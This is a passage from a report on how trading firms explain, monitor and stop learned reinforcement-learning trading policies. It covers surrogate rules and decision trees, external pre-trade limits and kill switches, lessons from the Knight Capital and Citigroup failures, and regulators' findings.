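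Attribution, the third route, explains one decision at a time. SHAP, a common method, adds the inputs one by one, in every possible order, and averages how much each input changes the result. If the signal η and the cost c are both 2.0, the earlier toy rule, size = η − 0.2c, gives 1.6, which the limit cuts to 1.5.

- If we start from zero and add the signal first, the order rises to 1.5, and adding the cost changes nothing.
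- If we add the cost first, the order is a sale of 0.4, and the signal then adds 1.9.

The averages are +1.7 for the signal and −0.2 for the cost. The order would have been 1.5 even at zero cost, but a reader of these figures would conclude that the cost reduced it. Attribution also gives staff no rule they could test on the next order.

Analysing a policy can suggest what it has learned. *Reinforcement Learning in Queue-Reactive Models* (2025) examines an execution policy in a simulated order book, looking at the importance of each input, the timing of trades and the policy's estimates of future reward. It concludes that the policy responds to market impact and to the imbalance between buying and selling volume.

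### Extracting a decision tree

A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the cost is above 5 basis points, and ends in an action. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) describes VIPER, a widely cited method for fitting a decision tree to a trained policy. VIPER needs the policy's action in any situation and an estimate of the future reward from each possible action.

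1. Run the original policy and record the situations it meets, with its action in each.
2. Draw a training sample from the record, choosing a situation more often if a wrong action there would cost more. The weight is the gap in expected reward between the policy's own action and the worst available one.
3. Fit a decision tree to the sample.
4. Run the tree, record the situations *it* meets, and add them to the record with the action that the original policy would have taken.
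5. Repeat from step 2, then keep the tree that performs best in a separate check.

The fourth step matters because a slightly wrong tree ends up in situations that the original policy never met. Suppose a policy has an hour to buy 6,000 shares and always stays close to its schedule. Its record contains no case of being 2,000 shares behind with ten minutes left. A tree that buys slightly too little each minute can end up there, with no example to imitate. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) also collects situations from both the policy and the tree, because errors otherwise accumulate. A trading firm has to do this step in a simulator or on recorded data, and recorded prices don't react to the tree's orders.

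The weighting in the second step keeps the tree small because the tree needs less detail for decisions that hardly matter, such as whether to buy now or a minute later in a quiet market. In the video game Pong, VIPER achieved a perfect score with a tree of 769 nodes (questions and end points), while the same procedure without the weighting needed 7,967. A harder task, making a simulated animal run, took 9,757 nodes, and the tree's reward was still about 4% lower than the original network's.

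Software can check a tree's behaviour over a whole range of inputs rather than only a sample, which is a large advantage over a network. For a simplified version of Pong, Bastani and colleagues extracted a 31-node tree that played perfectly in 50 test games. A solver then found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the tree could miss the ball. The researchers added a question at the top of the tree, and the solver proved that the repaired tree never loses.

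The original network did not fail from that starting position, so the copying introduced the fault. The proof likewise applies only to the tree, not the network. A trading firm could prove that a tree never sends an order above the limit, but if the firm kept trading with the network, the network could still send one.

A tree can also be too large to read. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026), trees limited to 15 questions per decision each contained about 1,800 questions in total, which is too many for a compliance officer to work through, though a solver can. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) raises a more basic objection to VIPER, which is that the extracted tree performs poorly if no tree approximates the original policy well.

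### Two trading policies turned into rules

The more informative trading experiment concerns options. A desk that owns call options on the S&P 500 sells some of the index to offset price moves. The amount it sells per option is called the hedge ratio, and the standard way to set it is the Black–Scholes formula. In *What Does Deep Hedging Actually Learn?*, Zernikov (2026) trained RL agents to choose the ratio each day, with a penalty for days with losses. The agents usually chose a lower ratio than the formula gives.

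Zernikov then used symbolic regression, a search for short formulas that fit the data, to express each agent's correction to the Black–Scholes ratio. The search never used data from the test year. For 2016 it produced

hedge ratio = Black–Scholes ratio + σ(eᵐ − 2.949)

with the result kept between 0 and 1. Here σ is the volatility implied by the option's price, and m is the index's forward price divided by the option's strike price. With m = 1 and σ = 0.20, the correction is −0.046, so a ratio of 0.500 becomes 0.454.

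Zernikov tested the agents and the formulas on each year from 2015 to 2023, using data that neither had seen:

| Compared with Black–Scholes | RL agent | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Average gain in reward | 0.528 | 1.131 |
| Years significantly better / worse on reward | 5 / 1 | 6 / 1 |
| Typical downside variance | 34% lower | 40% lower |

On average, the formulas performed better than the agents. One likely reason is that the formulas smooth out noise in the network. When Zernikov smoothed an agent's output directly, its hedge ratios changed by only 0.006 on average, but the gain in reward rose from 0.528 to 0.666.

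The formulas' ratios had an average correlation of 0.995 with the agents' ratios, but a high correlation was almost guaranteed, because every formula starts from the Black–Scholes ratio and the agents stay close to it. The formulas were supposed to capture the agents' departures from Black–Scholes. Those departures averaged only about 0.031, and the formulas' average error was 0.021. In 2017 the average error was 0.036, larger than the average departure of 0.009.

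Fidelity was also a poor guide to performance. The formula matched its agent most closely in 2022, with an average error of 0.012, but that was the only year in which it earned significantly less reward than the agent. It matched least closely in 2017, when it earned more reward than the agent.

Both the agent and the formula did worse than Black–Scholes in 2022. The index fell 19.9% that year, and on days when the index and the option fell together, the agent's smaller hedge recovered 92% of the loss on the option, compared with about 101% for Black–Scholes. Writing out the formula did not prevent this, but it lets a risk officer see that the rule nearly always sells less of the index than Black–Scholes does, and ask what happens in a long decline.

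The test included no transaction costs. The formulas also leave out the current holding, which was one of the agents' four inputs. When trading has a cost, the current holding affects whether a trade is worth making, so a formula for live trading would probably need it.

*So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli, 2025) studies an agent that used order-book data to buy one unit, sell one unit or do nothing. Like VIPER, the paper's method gives more weight to decisions with more at stake, but it learns from a fixed set of recorded decisions. That would suit a firm whose vendor doesn't allow repeated queries, though it means skipping VIPER's fourth step.

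The result was close to a one-line rule: buy if the best bid is for more units than the best offer, and sell if it is for fewer. Importance scores for the original agent were high for most of its inputs, so they would not have revealed this rule. Dispoto and colleagues call the rule's performance satisfactory, but they show profits only in a chart and give no fidelity figure. The test used a fixed order size and no transaction costs. The exercise was still worthwhile, because any trader would recognise the rule and ask whether it would stay profitable after the cost of trading so often.

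### A rule table for a sizing policy

In this invented example, a desk's signal requests an order, and a learned policy decides how much of it to trade. The firm fits four rules to past orders, then checks them on 2,000 others. The first rule from the top whose condition holds sets the size. An order counts as a match if the rule's size is within 500 shares of the policy's.

| Rule | Condition | Size change | Share of orders | Fidelity | Largest error |
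|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near limit | Order would take the holding above 90% of its limit | Trade only up to 90% | 4% | 99% | 600 shares |
| Volatile | Volatility in its top 5% | Halve the order | 5% | 78% | 9,000 shares |
| Costly | Expected cost above 5 basis points | Cut by 30% | 21% | 91% | 2,500 shares |
| Normal | Any other order | None | 70% | 97% | 1,200 shares |

Although overall fidelity is 95%, the volatile rule is wrong for more than one order in five, and by as much as 9,000 shares. Risk staff shouldn't rely on that rule until somebody has split it or found the missing input.

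Each rule also needs an owner and a test that a program can run. The trading benchmark by Cao and colleagues pairs every strategy description with automatic tests, and requires a log that connects each signal to the risk check, order and position that followed. Code that departs from the description counts as wrong in that benchmark, but when surrogate rules fail a test, it may mean only that they describe the learned policy incorrectly.

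| Rule | Owner | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Near limit | Risk | Request an order that would take the holding to 95% of its limit. The order should stop at 90%. |
| Volatile | Risk | Replay the 50 most volatile days on record. Orders should be half the requested size. |
| Costly | Trading desk | Raise the expected cost from 4 to 6 basis points and change nothing else. The order should fall by 30%. |
| Normal | Model validation | Replay 300 random orders. At least 95% should match the request. |

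Another way to test the rules is to swap buying and selling. *ORCAID* (2026), which extracts rules from control policies with continuous actions, mirrors the rules and forces the original policy to follow the mirrored versions. If performance improves, the policy had a weakness in the situations those rules cover. There may be a good reason for a sizing policy to halve its purchases but not its sales in a volatile market, but somebody at the firm should know that reason.

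The firm can use the table as a monitor by keeping the rules fixed and recalculating fidelity every week. Suppose 100 orders a week meet the costly condition, so about 91 should match. If orders are independent, 83 or fewer would match in less than 1% of weeks, so 83 is a reasonable alarm level. But orders in the same week share market conditions, so the firm should check that level against the variation in past weeks.

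Each rule needs its own alarm. If fidelity in the volatile row fell from 78% to 40%, overall fidelity would fall only from 95% to 93%.

When an alarm goes off, either the policy has changed or the market has moved into situations that the rules describe badly. Replaying the fixed library of situations shows which. If the policy still places the same orders in the library situations, the rules need refitting. Refitting them every week would hide drift, because fidelity would stay high as the policy changed.

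### Ways for good fidelity to mislead

Bastani and colleagues prove that a policy can differ from the best policy less often than another does and still perform worse. In their constructed 30-step example, one policy makes a single wrong choice and earns nothing, because the right choice at that step was the only way to the large reward. Another policy differs from the best one on 29 steps and earns almost the full amount.

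The remedy is to weight the surrogate's errors, but the choice of weight matters. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) weights each error by the return that followed, so the surrogate copies high-value actions most closely. That is sensible for a wind farm, where the aim is to maintain output. A risk department would do better to weight errors by order size or possible loss, since it cares most about situations in which the policy does badly.

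Quiet periods also distort fidelity. *Feature-driven reinforcement learning for photovoltaic in continuous intraday trading* (2025) checks a simple formula used in place of a more complex program that executes electricity trades. On days with meaningful trading, their profits and losses had an average correlation of 0.83. Most days had almost no profit to make, and including them made the fit look misleadingly poor. But quiet periods inflate a matching score like the one in the rule table. If a policy does nothing 90% of the time, a rule that never trades has 90% fidelity.

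Small errors can also add up. A rule that is always 400 shares too low counts as a perfect match in the table above, but over 20 orders a day it is wrong by 8,000 shares. The firm should therefore track the running total of signed errors alongside the percentage of matches. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026), a decision tree performed the original policy's task, balancing a pole, in all 50 test runs, but it switched rapidly between opposite forces where the original had pushed smoothly. A trading rule that did the same could hold the right position on average and lose money on every unnecessary trade.

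Refitting can also produce different rules. Zernikov's 2017 formula corrects the Black–Scholes ratio by m − 1.045, which looks nothing like the 2016 correction. With m = 1 and σ = 0.20, the correction is −0.046 in the 2016 formula and −0.045 in the 2017 one. At σ = 0.40, the 2016 correction doubles to −0.092, while the 2017 correction stays the same. Staff would therefore miss the change if they compared orders only in calm markets, but would see a completely new rule if they compared only the wording.

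Those two formulas describe agents trained on different data, so some of the difference may reflect a real difference between the agents. A firm can find out how much comes from the fitting by refitting the rules several times to the same frozen policy, each time on a different sample of situations. A rule that appears in only one of the fits is not a safe basis for a compliance test.

### When doing nothing looks like a mistake

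An auditor will look for decisions that seem wrong, such as failing to trade on a good signal. In *When Is Inaction a Mistake?*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) studied how to interpret such cases. They trained 50 policies in a simulated market with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and then froze them.

In the simulation, a hidden signal predicts the next return and fades by about 10% a step. The policy sees the signal mixed with noise of about the same size. It can be long, short or out of the market, and each change of position costs money. Because the researchers know exactly how the market works, they can calculate a near-optimal reference policy that uses the whole history of observations.

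They flagged a policy if it missed more than 10% of the value of the reference's recommended trades by standing still. They then changed the comparison in stages:

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Does the reference disagree with the policy's inaction? | 49 of 50 policies flagged |
| Does it still disagree when limited to what the policy can see? | 38 of 50 flagged |
| Would the missed trade help if the old policy then resumed? | No, for 99.3% of the missed value |
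| Would a new rule help if it made every decision? | Yes, for all 50 policies |

The first drop, from 49 to 38, occurs because the reference retains earlier observations and the policy doesn't. Some of the policy's apparent mistakes were therefore reasonable given the information it had.

The third and fourth results can both be true because a trade's value depends on what happens afterwards. Suppose buying costs 2, selling later costs another 2, and the signal is worth 1 in the first period and 10% less in each period after that. A trader who holds for ten periods earns about 6.5, or 2.5 after costs. If the old policy reacts to the next noisy reading by selling after one period, the same purchase earns 1 and costs 4, for a loss of 3. An auditor who knows the policy would sell that early should prefer that it not buy at all.

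Replacing a policy with a new rule helped when single corrections did not, because a rule that makes every decision can both buy and keep holding. Replacement raised the average reward per step by 0.245, with a 95% interval of 0.205 to 0.284. A second version of the rule, which used one standard mix of situations instead of those each policy had visited, improved only 39 of the 50 policies.

This means that correcting one row of the rule table won't necessarily improve the result. If compliance staff want the policy to stop halving its orders in volatile markets, the firm has to run the whole edited policy before approving the change. Nor does an audit that finds no profitable single correction show that the policy is sound.

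Zeng and colleagues also tried an intervention on real bitcoin prices, for which no optimal reference exists, using 50 policies trained on 2021–2023 data. When a policy was very likely to do nothing and order flow was strongly one-sided, their rule took a position in the direction of the flow and held it for an hour. They chose the settings on 2024 data and kept them unchanged for 2025. The average result improved by 135 basis points a day, and 46 of the 50 policies did better.

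Most of that gain came from lower trading costs, not from catching missed trades. Trading costs fell by 139 basis points a day, while returns before costs fell by almost 4. At 1.5 basis points per unit traded, the saving amounts to about 92 fewer units traded a day, presumably because the one-hour hold stopped the policies from changing positions so often. The original policies were therefore losing well over 1% a day to costs. Zeng and colleagues do not claim that the improved policies beat staying out of the market, which earns zero.

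### Explanation or output monitoring

FMSB argues that attempts to explain the inner workings of complex models will meet "practical limits", and that firms should put more effort into monitoring outputs and into independent controls. It reasons that a firm can judge results even if it can't say what caused them. Its example is a price forecast, which anyone can compare with the price that followed.

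A firm has no such comparison for order size. Output monitoring can also detect a change in behaviour without giving the firm a reason it could offer a client or a regulator. FMSB acknowledges this difficulty in another example, where an AI system adjusts the prices a dealer quotes to clients. If a client complains, the dealer may be unable to show that the price was fair.

In a February 2026 briefing, the EU's markets supervisor set out expectations for algorithmic trading, including the use of AI (ESMA, 2026). According to a law firm's summary, Linklaters' *MiFID II*, firms should be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions, and compliance staff should have at least a general understanding of how the systems work. The summary doesn't mention a required method of explanation or a minimum fidelity.

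These positions are closer than they sound, because a firm can build a rule table entirely from the policy's inputs and outputs, without interpreting the network's weights. The table is then a form of output monitoring that also gives staff something they can explain. The main disagreement is over policies that no short set of rules describes well. FMSB's approach would let such a policy trade inside independent limits. A firm using one might satisfy ESMA with a general account of the policy but still be unable to explain the policy's orders in a volatile market, which a supervisor is most likely to ask about.

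Those who prefer readable models would not release that policy at all. JPMorgan moved in this direction when it switched from deep learning to simpler currency models. The usual objection is that simpler models perform worse, and Dispoto and colleagues acknowledge that linear rules may miss more intricate behaviour. But Zernikov's formulas earned more reward than the networks they came from, and on average they did better than a standard correction to Black–Scholes fitted to the previous year's data. So the network was useful for finding the formulas, even though the desk didn't need it to trade.

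That is one task with four inputs and no trading costs, and a policy such as RBC's Aiden has far more inputs. For a sizing policy with only a few inputs, a firm should at least test whether the extracted rules can do the trading themselves. If they can, staff will be checking the same rules that send the orders. If the rules lose too much money, the firm can keep trading with the network and use the rules as a description of it. It would then report fidelity row by row and set limits on order size that don't depend on the description being right.

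## Which controls stay outside the policy, and what do people need in order to stop it?

Limits on price, order size, message rate and total position stay outside the policy, in ordinary code that can refuse an order whatever the model calculates. To stop the policy, people need a screen that compares its actual position with the expected one, authority to act without asking permission, and a plan for the positions it leaves behind. The best evidence comes from regulators' investigations of two failures, at Knight Capital in 2012 and Citigroup in 2022. Neither involved a learned policy, but in both, faulty orders reached the market even though several controls were working.

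### What each control checks

The limits in this table are invented, for a desk that sends orders like the earlier one for 6,000 shares at $50.

| Control | What it checks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Price collar | Gap between the order's price and a reference price | A bid above $51 fails a 2% collar |
| Maximum volume | Shares in one order | 60,000 shares fail a limit of 15,000 |
| Maximum value | Price times quantity | 15,000 shares at $500 fail a limit of $1 million |
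| Message limit | New orders, changes and cancellations per second | The 51st message in a second fails a limit of 50 |
| Execution throttle | How often a strategy has traded since a person last enabled it | Trading pauses after 200 fills |
| Position limit | The holding plus all open orders | A total of 165,000 shares fails a limit of 150,000 |

A kill switch cancels open orders and blocks new ones when somebody presses it or another control triggers it. It does no checks of its own, and it doesn't sell what the firm already holds.

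Limits on single orders are easy to get around by accident. An execution algorithm that splits 60,000 shares into twelve orders of 5,000 passes the volume check twelve times. Deloitte, summarising guidance from the EU's markets supervisor, ESMA, therefore lists cumulative checks among the controls a firm needs. The position limit has to count open orders for the same reason. If the desk holds 140,000 shares and has five open bids for 5,000 each, filling any one of them is harmless, but filling all five would take the holding to 165,000.

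Share counts don't work for every product. A firm that sells even one call option can face unlimited losses. *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (2026), a study of options-trading agents built on LLMs, points out that software can calculate an option order's worst loss at expiry exactly, so the check can use that figure instead.

### Why the policy must not apply its own limits

The toy rule, size = η − 0.2c, has its limit of 1.5 units, or 15,000 shares, inside the formula. A bad edit or a corrupted file that changes the formula can also remove the limit. A second copy of the limit in the gateway, the last program an order passes through before it leaves the firm, would still work.

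The gateway also needs its own data. Suppose the policy's price feed freezes at $50 while the market falls to $40. A price collar that uses the same feed will approve a bid at $50, which is 25% above the market, but one with a separate feed will reject it.

Designers of LLM trading agents recommend the same separation. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) describes an agent for prediction markets whose orders must pass five fixed limits, on the size of each trade, total exposure, exposure to any one event, the loss on each position and the account's fall from its peak. Each refusal comes with a reason an auditor can read. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of such systems, also recommends keeping position limits and kill switches outside the model's reasoning. Neither source measures how many losses the limits prevented.

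Aldridge and Krawciw call limits necessary but not sufficient, because a policy can exploit a flaw in its reward function without exceeding any limit.

### Blocks and warnings

A hard block stops an order, and no individual trader can override it. A soft block is a warning that the trader can dismiss. Hard blocks are mandatory and ESMA strongly recommends soft ones, according to *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, a summary by the law firm CMS.

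A soft block does nothing if a policy sends orders directly and nobody is there to read the warning. The gateway should hold the order until a named person releases it, and cancel it if nobody does within about a minute.

The threshold determines whether that person will read the warnings. If signals and costs are normally distributed with the standard deviations in Aldridge and Krawciw's synthetic test (0.5 for signals and 1.0 for costs), a desk that sends 40 orders a day would send one above 12,000 shares about once a day. With a threshold of 8,000 shares, it would get five or six warnings a day, nearly all about ordinary orders, and the trader would soon learn to click through them.

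### When a limit binds more often

On the same assumptions, about 0.5% of the policy's orders, or one a week, are for more than 15,000 shares. If retraining triples the policy's sensitivity to cost, from 0.2 to 0.6, the figure rises to 5.5%, or 11 orders a week. The gateway stops all 11 and no money is lost. These blocked orders are evidence that the policy has changed, which people could easily miss if they record them only as proof that the control works.

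If orders are independent, five or more blocks in a week would occur by chance about once in 200 weeks, so five is a reasonable alarm level. But the count can't identify the cause, because an unchanged policy will hit the limit about four times a week if costs become twice as variable. Replaying recorded situations through the policy can show whether the policy or the costs changed.

The firm can easily lose this signal. If the policy cuts its own orders to 15,000 shares, no larger order reaches the gateway and the count stays at zero, so the firm has to log the size before the cut. If the gateway trims large orders instead of refusing them, a faulty policy keeps trading at the maximum size. If somebody tired of the blocks raises the limit to 20,000 shares, the changed policy hits it only twice a week and the alarm doesn't go off.

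### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US listed shares. It had written new code for its order router, the program that splits parent orders into child orders, to prepare for an upcoming New York Stock Exchange programme for retail investors. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described what went wrong in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013).

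The new code reused a setting that had once switched on a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. In 2005 Knight moved the counter Power Peg used to detect when a parent order was full, and didn't test the function again. In July 2012 a technician missed one of the router's eight servers when installing the new code, and nobody checked the installation.

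When trading began, the eighth server ran Power Peg, which kept sending child orders because it no longer counted fills. In about 45 minutes, the server turned 212 parent orders into more than 4 million trades. Knight was left with unwanted long positions of $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and short positions of $3.15 billion in 74 others. It lost more than $460 million.

Knight checked orders before they reached the router but not adequately after they left it. No automatic control enforced the $2 million limit on the account that received the unwanted trades. If the positions built up at an even pace, they passed that limit within the first second. Senior staff saw the positions growing on a screen that didn't show the limits, gave no alerts and lagged when trading was heavy. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had also sent staff 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg, but the firm hadn't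 designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them.

Knight had no procedure for such an incident, so its technology staff looked for the fault while the router kept trading. They made things worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which started Power Peg on those too. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million settlement in its first enforcement action under the rule that requires brokers to control their access to the market.

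Knight could have caught the fault by comparing the shares leaving the router with the shares customers had ordered. That check doesn't require understanding the code in between, so it works equally well for a neural network.

The failed rollback is a more specific warning. A firm that retrains every month has twelve old policies after a year. Restoring last month's policy after a fault may not work, because it may need inputs in a format that the surrounding software no longer supplies, just as Power Peg needed a counter that had moved. The firm should rehearse the rollback in a test system and make sure that no setting on a live server can start a retired version.

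### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

A trader at Citigroup's London broker wanted to sell $58 million of European shares as a hedge. The trader typed 58 million into the field for index units instead of the field for dollars, which created a basket of orders worth $444 billion. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) followed the basket through the bank's systems in the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024):

| Stage | Orders | Value |
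|---|---|---|
| Basket as entered | 349 | $444bn |
| Stopped by hard blocks at order entry | 58 | $248bn |
| Refused by the trading system | 7 | $7bn |
| Suspended after trading had begun | 242 | $163bn |
| Still free to trade when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6bn |

The controls stopped most of the basket, but Citigroup still sold $1.4 billion of shares, 24 times what the trader had intended. An index of European shares outside the UK fell just over 4% within five minutes, and the bank lost $48 million. It might have sold far more if the execution algorithm had not been spreading the orders over the whole day.

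A pop-up did warn the trader, but it listed 711 messages, and only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the financial soundness of large UK banks and brokers, 65 of the messages were hard blocks. The trader dismissed all the others with one click.

One of those soft warnings covered the basket's total value, with a threshold of $100 million. A data feed had failed, so the warning said that the system couldn't find the total. The same failure set the index price to −1, and the field the trader used to check the value showed −58,000,000, which looked right. A final box showed about $196 billion, but the trader clicked "OK".

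The main missing control was a hard block on the total value of a basket. Citigroup's New York desk had had one since 2013, but in London the hard limit on value applied only to each order, at $2 billion. Another control suspended trading in a share once its price had moved 15% since the order arrived. Staff had raised that threshold from 5% during the market turmoil of March 2020, and nobody had reviewed it since. Within two weeks of the incident, the bank added a $4 billion block on baskets, cut the limit for single orders to $250 million and returned the price threshold to 5%.

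Monitoring also failed. The team that normally watched these orders was on leave, and the desk covering for it didn't escalate 284 alerts about large orders. A third team's software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders, and that team's email arrived 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the basket. The trader was the first to notice, 11 minutes after sending the basket, because a risk screen showed a short position of $800 million instead of the expected long position of $1.075 billion. Cancelling took another three minutes and several attempts.

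A learned policy could make a similar mistake if an upstream system started sending it dollar amounts instead of share counts. Its hard blocks should cover totals and reject any order whose value they can't calculate. If staff loosen a limit in a crisis, the change needs an expiry date. The PRA also found that Citigroup had tested its systems individually but never tested a trade's flow through all of them. To run that test on a learned policy, staff would replace the model's output with an absurd order size in a test environment and see which control stops it.

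### From alert to full stop

No published standard sets out a response sequence for learned policies. The sequence below is an example, and its triggers and times would depend on how fast the desk trades.

| Step | Trigger | What changes | Who can order it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | Five size blocks in a week, or a slippage alarm | Trading continues while somebody investigates | Automatic; the trader on duty must respond within five minutes |
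| Reduced size | No explanation after 30 minutes, or a second alarm | The desk gives the policy half its usual parent orders | Trader or risk officer on duty |
| Fallback | Replay shows changed orders, or nobody can confirm the version | A simple schedule trades the remaining quantity | Head of desk or risk officer on duty |
| Full stop | A breach of the position or loss limit, duplicate orders, or orders nobody can explain | The kill switch cancels open orders and blocks new ones | Automatic, or the trader, risk officer or technology officer on duty |
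| Restart | Somebody has found the cause and tested the repair | Small orders first, then normal size | Business owner and head of risk together |

A serious fault should trigger a full stop immediately. Knight's eventual loss averaged about $10 million per minute of faulty trading, so an hour of escalation would have been useless. One person should be able to stop the policy alone, but restarting it should require two people. Letting one person stop it will cause some unnecessary stops, which are expensive if each one closes every position, as Sanderink's simulated gate did.

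Lowering a size limit does not always reduce the size of trades. Halving the toy rule's limit to 7,500 shares, for example, has no effect on an order for 6,000. Halving every order after the policy has chosen it does reduce size, but an execution policy will then detect that it is behind schedule and may place a larger order next time. Halving the parent order avoids both problems because the policy then works normally on a smaller task. This applies only to new parent orders, so the fallback also has to deal with any already under way.

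The fallback must not depend on the part of the system that failed. A schedule that trades evenly over the remaining time needs only the clock, the quantity left and a count of fills. That count should come from the trading venue's confirmations instead of the policy's records. If the firm doesn't know how much has already traded, it should stop trading rather than switch to the fallback, since a fallback with the wrong count would repeat Knight's mistake.

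The switch that stops a hosted policy belongs in the firm's own gateway. In its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), ESMA expects a firm to be able to suspend an outsourced algorithm without the provider's consent.

### Stopping with open positions

After a full stop, the policy sends no more orders, but the firm still carries the risk of the shares it holds. Suppose the policy holds 150,000 shares at $50, worth $7.5 million, and the price typically moves 2% a day. If the firm waits overnight to sell, it faces a typical gain or loss of $150,000. If a million shares trade each day and the firm limits its sales to a tenth of that volume, selling the whole position takes a day and a half.

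Selling everything within an hour would mean trading about as many shares as the whole market normally does in that time. In 37 stocks, Knight's own trades made up more than half the volume and the price moved by more than 10%. A kill switch that automatically sells every position could therefore do more damage than the fault that triggered it.

Stopping only one of two offsetting orders can also create a new position. The PRA describes a case from May 2018, when Citigroup was due to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares for a client at the closing price. The exchange rejected both orders as too large. Staff split the purchase in two and got 2 million shares into the closing auction, but they didn't notice that the sale had failed until the auction was over. The bank lost $2.7 million when the price fell back the next morning. If a policy hedges shares with futures, a switch that stops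 only the futures orders can leave the firm exposed in the same way.

A reduce-only mode is a step between normal trading and a full stop. The gateway rejects any order that would enlarge or reverse the position. If the position is 150,000 shares long, the gateway accepts a sale of 20,000 but rejects any purchase or a sale of 160,000. People can then hold the position, hedge it or sell it gradually, and the firm should decide in advance who makes that choice. If the orders belong to a client, somebody also has to tell the client how much remains unfilled.

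Some members of a UK forum of firms and academics worry about the same problem on a larger scale. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), which record members' views rather than the Bank's policy, include the example of a kill switch that shuts off one system and also blocks payments across the financial system.

### Can a person approve every order?

A trader can realistically approve every parent order on a slow desk, where 40 orders over a 390-minute trading day is about one every ten minutes. But if each parent order becomes 50 child orders, the trader has to approve one about every 12 seconds and can't give any of them real thought. Approval can also be too easy to give, as when the Citigroup trader approved a $196 billion basket with a single click.

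Regulators said much the same in 2026. In *Renaissance at market speed*, a February speech to heads of trading, the FCA's chief executive, Rathi (2026), said that at market speed "you can't have a human approving every decision". Rathi wanted firms to set guardrails beforehand, monitor outcomes while the model trades, and guard against drift afterwards. In May, Alexander (2026) reported in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board put more weight on overall accountability.

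At roundtables in late 2025, firms told the Bank of England (2026) that AI agents challenge the idea of keeping a human in the loop. Several wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and guardrails around outcomes, though firms have an interest in saying so because human approval slows them down. FMSB favours monitoring outputs, while one member of the Bank's consortium thought firms might need to monitor individual components in real time because errors could become hard to detect.

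People can still approve things that change slowly, including the policy version, its limits, any loosening of a limit, and the restart after a stop. During trading, the gateway has to act first, and people decide what happens next.

### One page for risk and compliance

Risk and compliance staff need a regular report they can read in five minutes. This invented example covers the week after the toy policy's sensitivity to cost rose to 0.6.

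| Item | This week | Expected or approved |
|---|---|---|
| Policy version on every server | 14 | 14, approved 2 November |
| Orders refused as too large | 11 of 200 | 1 |
| Size warnings released by a trader | 14 of 14, typically within 4 seconds | About 4, each with a reason |
| Largest position, including open orders | 138,000 shares | Limit 150,000 |
| Match with the readable rule for volatile markets | 61% | 78% |
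| Slippage against the simple schedule | 1 basis point worse | No worse |
| Limits changed | Price collar widened from 2% to 4% | Expires Friday |
| Slowest response to an alert | 14 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Last test of the kill switch | 23 days ago | Every 30 days |

No limit was broken this week, but the page should still worry its readers. The refusals and the poorer match with the rules suggest version 14 behaves differently from the previous version. The four-second releases suggest the trader isn't reading the warnings. Below the table, the desk should state in two or three sentences what it thinks happened, what decision it wants, and who will make it by when.

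That last part matters because people don't always act on reports. The PRA found that Citigroup's own risk and compliance teams had repeatedly identified weaknesses in its trading controls before May 2022. The page also covers only the policies someone has listed. Knight's written description of its controls left out entire trading desks, and staff had to spend considerable time correcting it before they could review anything.

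### What the FCA found at ten firms

In August 2025, the FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* reported on ten principal trading firms, which trade with their own money. All ten had adequate pre-trade controls, and many ran them at an internal gateway that blocked any order that failed them. Most kept complete inventories of their algorithms. The better inventories recorded each algorithm's purpose, owner, markets and the people approved to run it.

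The FCA found that compliance staff at some firms had strong technical skills and challenged developers before an algorithm went live. At others, they knew too little to question how the algorithms traded, or took little part in the main decisions about them. Some had a weak understanding of the pre-trade controls. The FCA also found cases in which nobody clearly owned a control, or in which the board received no information about new deployments. Some users of third-party algorithms had a poor understanding of how the vendor had developed them.

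A learned policy makes this gap more serious. A compliance officer who struggles to understand a price collar is unlikely to ask why a retrained model has started hitting its size limit. The firm also cannot assume that its risk department will fill the gap, because participants at the Bank of England's roundtables reported a shortage of AI skills in risk departments too.

The review is limited as evidence because it mostly uses words such as "some" and "many" instead of counts, and its ten trading firms can't represent banks or fund managers. It also covered algorithmic trading in general, not learned policies. The FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), a reply to an information request, states that the regulator had asked two of the firms for attestations, which are formal confirmations that a firm will make the required improvements.

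### How many firms have AI governance?

The available figures suggest that many finance professionals lack a working framework for AI agents, but they don't measure how common this is in trading. Aldridge and Krawciw argue that the true share is probably higher than the 88% in their LinkedIn poll, because people who follow AI closely were more likely to answer. The bias could just as easily run the other way, since people frustrated by missing governance also have a reason to respond. Aldridge and Krawciw don't report how many people took part, and several respondents could have worked at the same firm.

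Their second figure comes from Form ADV, the public disclosure that investment advisers file with the SEC. Among 100 of the largest US money managers, 75 disclosed some use of AI, and 24 of those (32%) disclosed a formal policy for governing it. Anyone can check the filings, which makes this better evidence than the poll. But a manager may have a policy without mentioning it, and "AI use" includes tools that never place a trade. The sample also leaves out smaller managers, who may have fewer staff to write or enforce a policy.

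## Which rules apply when a learned policy sets order size?

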